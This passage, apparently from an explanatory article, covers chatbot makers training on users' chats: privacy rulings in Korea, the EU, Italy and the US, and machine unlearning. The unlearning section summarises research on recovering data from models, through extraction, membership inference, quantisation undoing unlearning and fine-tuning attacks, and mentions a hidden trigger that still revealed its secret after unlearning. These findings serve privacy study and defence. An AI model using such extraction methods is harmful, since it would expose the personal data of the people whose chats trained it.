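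The fine comes to about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the roughly 600,000 users, which is unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn much from a chatbot. The ruling may matter more as a standard for the wording of privacy terms. Google's notice for Gemini also lists "develop new services" among its purposes, but it states that these uses include generative AI models and that people review some of the data, details that Scatter Lab's terms left out. The decision was less obvious in 2021 than it looks now; the regulator's chairman admitted that even the experts had disagreed.

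Users also sued for damages. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on June 12, 2025, and the case is under appeal, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### The European Union: a legal ground and a right to object

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, so they would cover Dana. Three of the grounds matter for chats:

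- *Consent*, which the person must give freely, for a specific purpose and by a clear action. A box that the company ticked in advance doesn't count.
- *Contract*, which covers what the company must do to provide the service, such as reading a question in order to answer it.
- *Legitimate interests*, which covers a use the company has good reason for, as long as the person's own interests don't outweigh it.

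Companies can't rely on consent to train on chats by default, because a user who never opens the settings has taken no action to agree. They therefore rely mostly on legitimate interests. Google's notice lists contract as the legal ground for answering users, legitimate interests for improving its models with chats, and consent for training on voice recordings. People have a right to object when a company uses their data under legitimate interests, which is why Meta has an objection form rather than a question at sign-up.

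The GDPR gives health information special protection, and legitimate interests is not among the exceptions that allow its use. The shop would probably need Dana's explicit consent to train on the sentence about her hip operation. A company that trains on millions of chats can't avoid all such sentences, because scrubbing tools miss many of them.

#### Opinion 28/2024

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. It accepts that legitimate interests can justify training, subject to three tests. Applied to Dana's shop, they would run like this:

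1. The interest must be lawful and real. Giving customers correct answers about returns qualifies.
2. Training on the chats must be necessary. The shop would struggle here, because retrieval would do the job without any training.
3. The customer's interests must not outweigh the shop's. Much depends on whether Dana could reasonably expect this use, and mentioning it in a privacy notice doesn't settle that.

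Under the Opinion, a trained model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether through direct attacks on the weights or through ordinary questions. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators can look at how well a model resists extraction and membership inference, so the experiments described earlier are directly relevant to its legal status. The models that revealed most of the repeated contact details would not count as anonymous.

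If a model isn't anonymous, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the chats it was trained on. A regulator that finds the training unlawful can fine the company or order it to erase part of the dataset or, as a last resort, the model. If the company has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't cover later use of the model, even if the original training was unlawful. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep their models from memorising personal data.

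The Opinion sets general criteria and leaves national regulators to assess individual companies, so Meta goes too far in claiming that it "affirmed" that Meta's approach met its legal obligations. Fortune (2025) reported that the privacy group noyb had complained to several of those regulators about Meta's plans before the company began. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training on public posts. The court refused, and Meta went ahead that month.

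#### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's regulator has taken the strongest action against a chatbot maker. It blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, until OpenAI gave users more information and a way to refuse training. In December 2024 it fined the company 15 million euros after finding that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first settling on a proper legal basis, had told users too little, had not reported the March 2023 leak to the regulator and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how ChatGPT uses people's data.

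OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome appears to have annulled it in March 2026, which would leave Europe without a standing penalty in its best-known case about chatbot training. The Irish regulator has been the lead authority for OpenAI's conduct since the company set up its European headquarters in Dublin.

### The United States: orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law that requires a legal ground for training. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has sometimes made companies destroy what they built with users' data. In the first such order, in 2019, the FTC required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data.

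Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, settled with the FTC in 2021. It had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

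Deleting a model is a heavier penalty than most fines, because the company loses the product as well as the data. But these companies had either misled people or broken a law about children, so the cases don't establish that training by default is illegal when the company announces it. In 2024 the FTC warned that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. That may be one reason Anthropic applied its new terms only to new or resumed chats, and GitHub announced its start date a month ahead. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC orders that burden AI development, so new orders to delete models look less likely.

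States have gone further. Californians can ask many companies to delete their personal information. A 2024 amendment specifies that this information can exist in an AI system that can output it, but doesn't explain how a company should delete it from the system.

### Why a trained model can't simply forget

Opting out mostly affects future training. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. xAI promises the same, and Anthropic also stops using older chats. But a user's data stays in models that have already been trained and in training runs that have already started, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains. If a user opts out after a month, the model may already have learned from her chats in the second week. With a product that retrains as often as Cursor's, she may have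 less than a day to opt out before the model learns from her chats.

The company can't undo the training by subtracting Dana's part, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Her chat changed the weights slightly, which changed the later updates computed from other people's chats. Her influence may also have passed into a reward model, synthetic chats or a smaller model trained on the first one's answers.

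#### Retraining without the chat

The only exact way to remove a chat's influence is to retrain from the last version of the model that wasn't trained on it. For the shop, that means repeating the fine-tuning from the pre-trained model with 4,999 chats instead of 5,000, which is practical with LoRA. A large chatbot maker that mixes chats into long training runs would have to repeat a great deal of training for every deletion request.

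A company can save work by collecting deletion requests and leaving the deleted chats out of the next model's training data. Anthropic's terms amount to this. For the method to work, the next model must start from weights that were never trained on those chats, and the old model must go out of use. A company that keeps updating the same model, as Cursor does, carries the chats' influence into later versions. A company that has published a model's weights can't make others stop using it.

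#### Training in separable parts

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the data so that each record affects only one of several models. The company splits its 5,000 chats into ten equal groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. When Dana asks for deletion, it retrains only the model trained on her chat, using the other 499 chats in its group. The company can also save copies of each model during training and restart from the last copy made before her chat was used.

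In experiments with small classifiers, this made deletion 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, with little loss of accuracy. The advantage shrinks when many people request deletion at once. If 20 customers in random groups do so in the same week, they will affect about nine of the ten models on average. The method is even harder to use with language models, because each answer would require running ten models, each trained on only a tenth of the chats.

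Companies that serve other companies can use a cheaper variant, in which they train a separate LoRA on each customer's data. When a customer leaves, the provider only has to delete that customer's LoRA file, because the shared model was never trained on the customer's data. However, improvements learned from one customer don't reach the others, and sharing improvements across users is the main reason companies give for training on consumer chats.

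#### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning skips the retraining and trains the finished model to stop producing the unwanted text, usually while also training it on other text to preserve its general ability. This takes far less computation, but the weights may still encode the text in a form that another prompt or treatment can bring out. For example, Che and colleagues' hidden trigger still produced its secret after the unlearning had passed its check.

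Quantisation, which companies use to make models smaller by rounding their weights, can accidentally restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. In *Does your LLM truly unlearn?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general ability. The models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, but 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each. These methods change the weights as little as possible, and four bits allow only 16 different values, so most of the changed weights round to the same value as the originals. An attacker needs no special skill to do this, since people who run open models on their own computers routinely round the weights.

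In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, then tried to recover them. They fine-tuned the models on some of the facts and tested them on the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. The attack restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

Chats may be easier to remove than those figures suggest, because a company that trains on them usually does so in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger studied facts learned in pre-training and found that tests of unlearning that use information added later, in fine-tuning, can overstate how well it works. That could also explain why the *Sleeping Secrets* attack recovered almost nothing after unlearning, since its models had learned the Enron addresses in an extra round of training. Still, nobody has shown that unlearning a real user's chat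 from a commercial chatbot stops a determined attacker from recovering it.

Unlearning also creates two privacy problems. The company needs the text to train against it, so it has to keep Dana's chat until the unlearning is finished. And someone with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can compare their losses on a suspected message, as in membership inference. A large rise in loss would suggest that the person who wrote the message asked for its removal.

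Opinion 28/2024 mentions unlearning as one way to respond when people complain that a model has memorised their data, but doesn't treat it as equal to deletion. Differentially private training prevents some of this memorisation, but users may still need to request deletion because the company still holds the chat log.

### The argument over default consent

Companies argue that training on chats makes the product better for everyone, including people who never share theirs. OpenAI says that training on users' content makes its models more accurate and safer. Anthropic says it also helps detect scams and abuse, with fewer harmless conversations flagged by mistake. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft's employees raised Copilot's acceptance rates in several programming languages, and it wants data from the public to cover a wider range of work. Meta wants its models to understand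 European dialects, humour and local knowledge.

Critics mostly accept that training on users' chats helps. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, acknowledges that more training data tends to make AI tools more accurate and useful, but argues that people should always be able to refuse. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what should happen to people who have made no choice.

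The companies' best reply is that few people change default settings, so an opt-in system would leave them with a small and unrepresentative group. Enthusiasts would sign up, and the models would learn little from customers who use the product once or write in a less common language. This argument has some merit, since data from more people tends to train better models than the same amount from fewer. But a company may not need many users, since Jin and colleagues got their gains from 1,268. If 2% of a product's ten million users opted in, the company would have 200,000, and it could pay people from missing groups to contribute.

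Critics base their main objection on the same inertia. If few people change a setting, the default decides for nearly everyone, and their leaving it alone is weak evidence of what they want. Many users probably don't know the setting exists. The ChatGPT users whose images leaked had not opted out, but that is much weaker than agreeing. Iruda's users had at least clicked on a set of terms, and the Korean regulator didn't accept even that as consent.

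Companies also treat business customers differently from consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and GitHub all exclude business accounts from training by default. Businesses negotiate contracts, have lawyers and would go elsewhere if a supplier trained on their trade secrets. Consumers often pay little or nothing, so a company can fairly ask for something in return. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic apply the same default to monthly subscribers as to free users.

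GitHub defends its default partly by pointing to "established industry practices". AI Policy Log's list partly supports this, but it also includes nine tools that don't train on users' data by default, among them Microsoft Copilot, Apple Intelligence, Slack and Zoom. Several of these are sold mainly to businesses, so their makers may have chosen this default because those customers would refuse training anyway.
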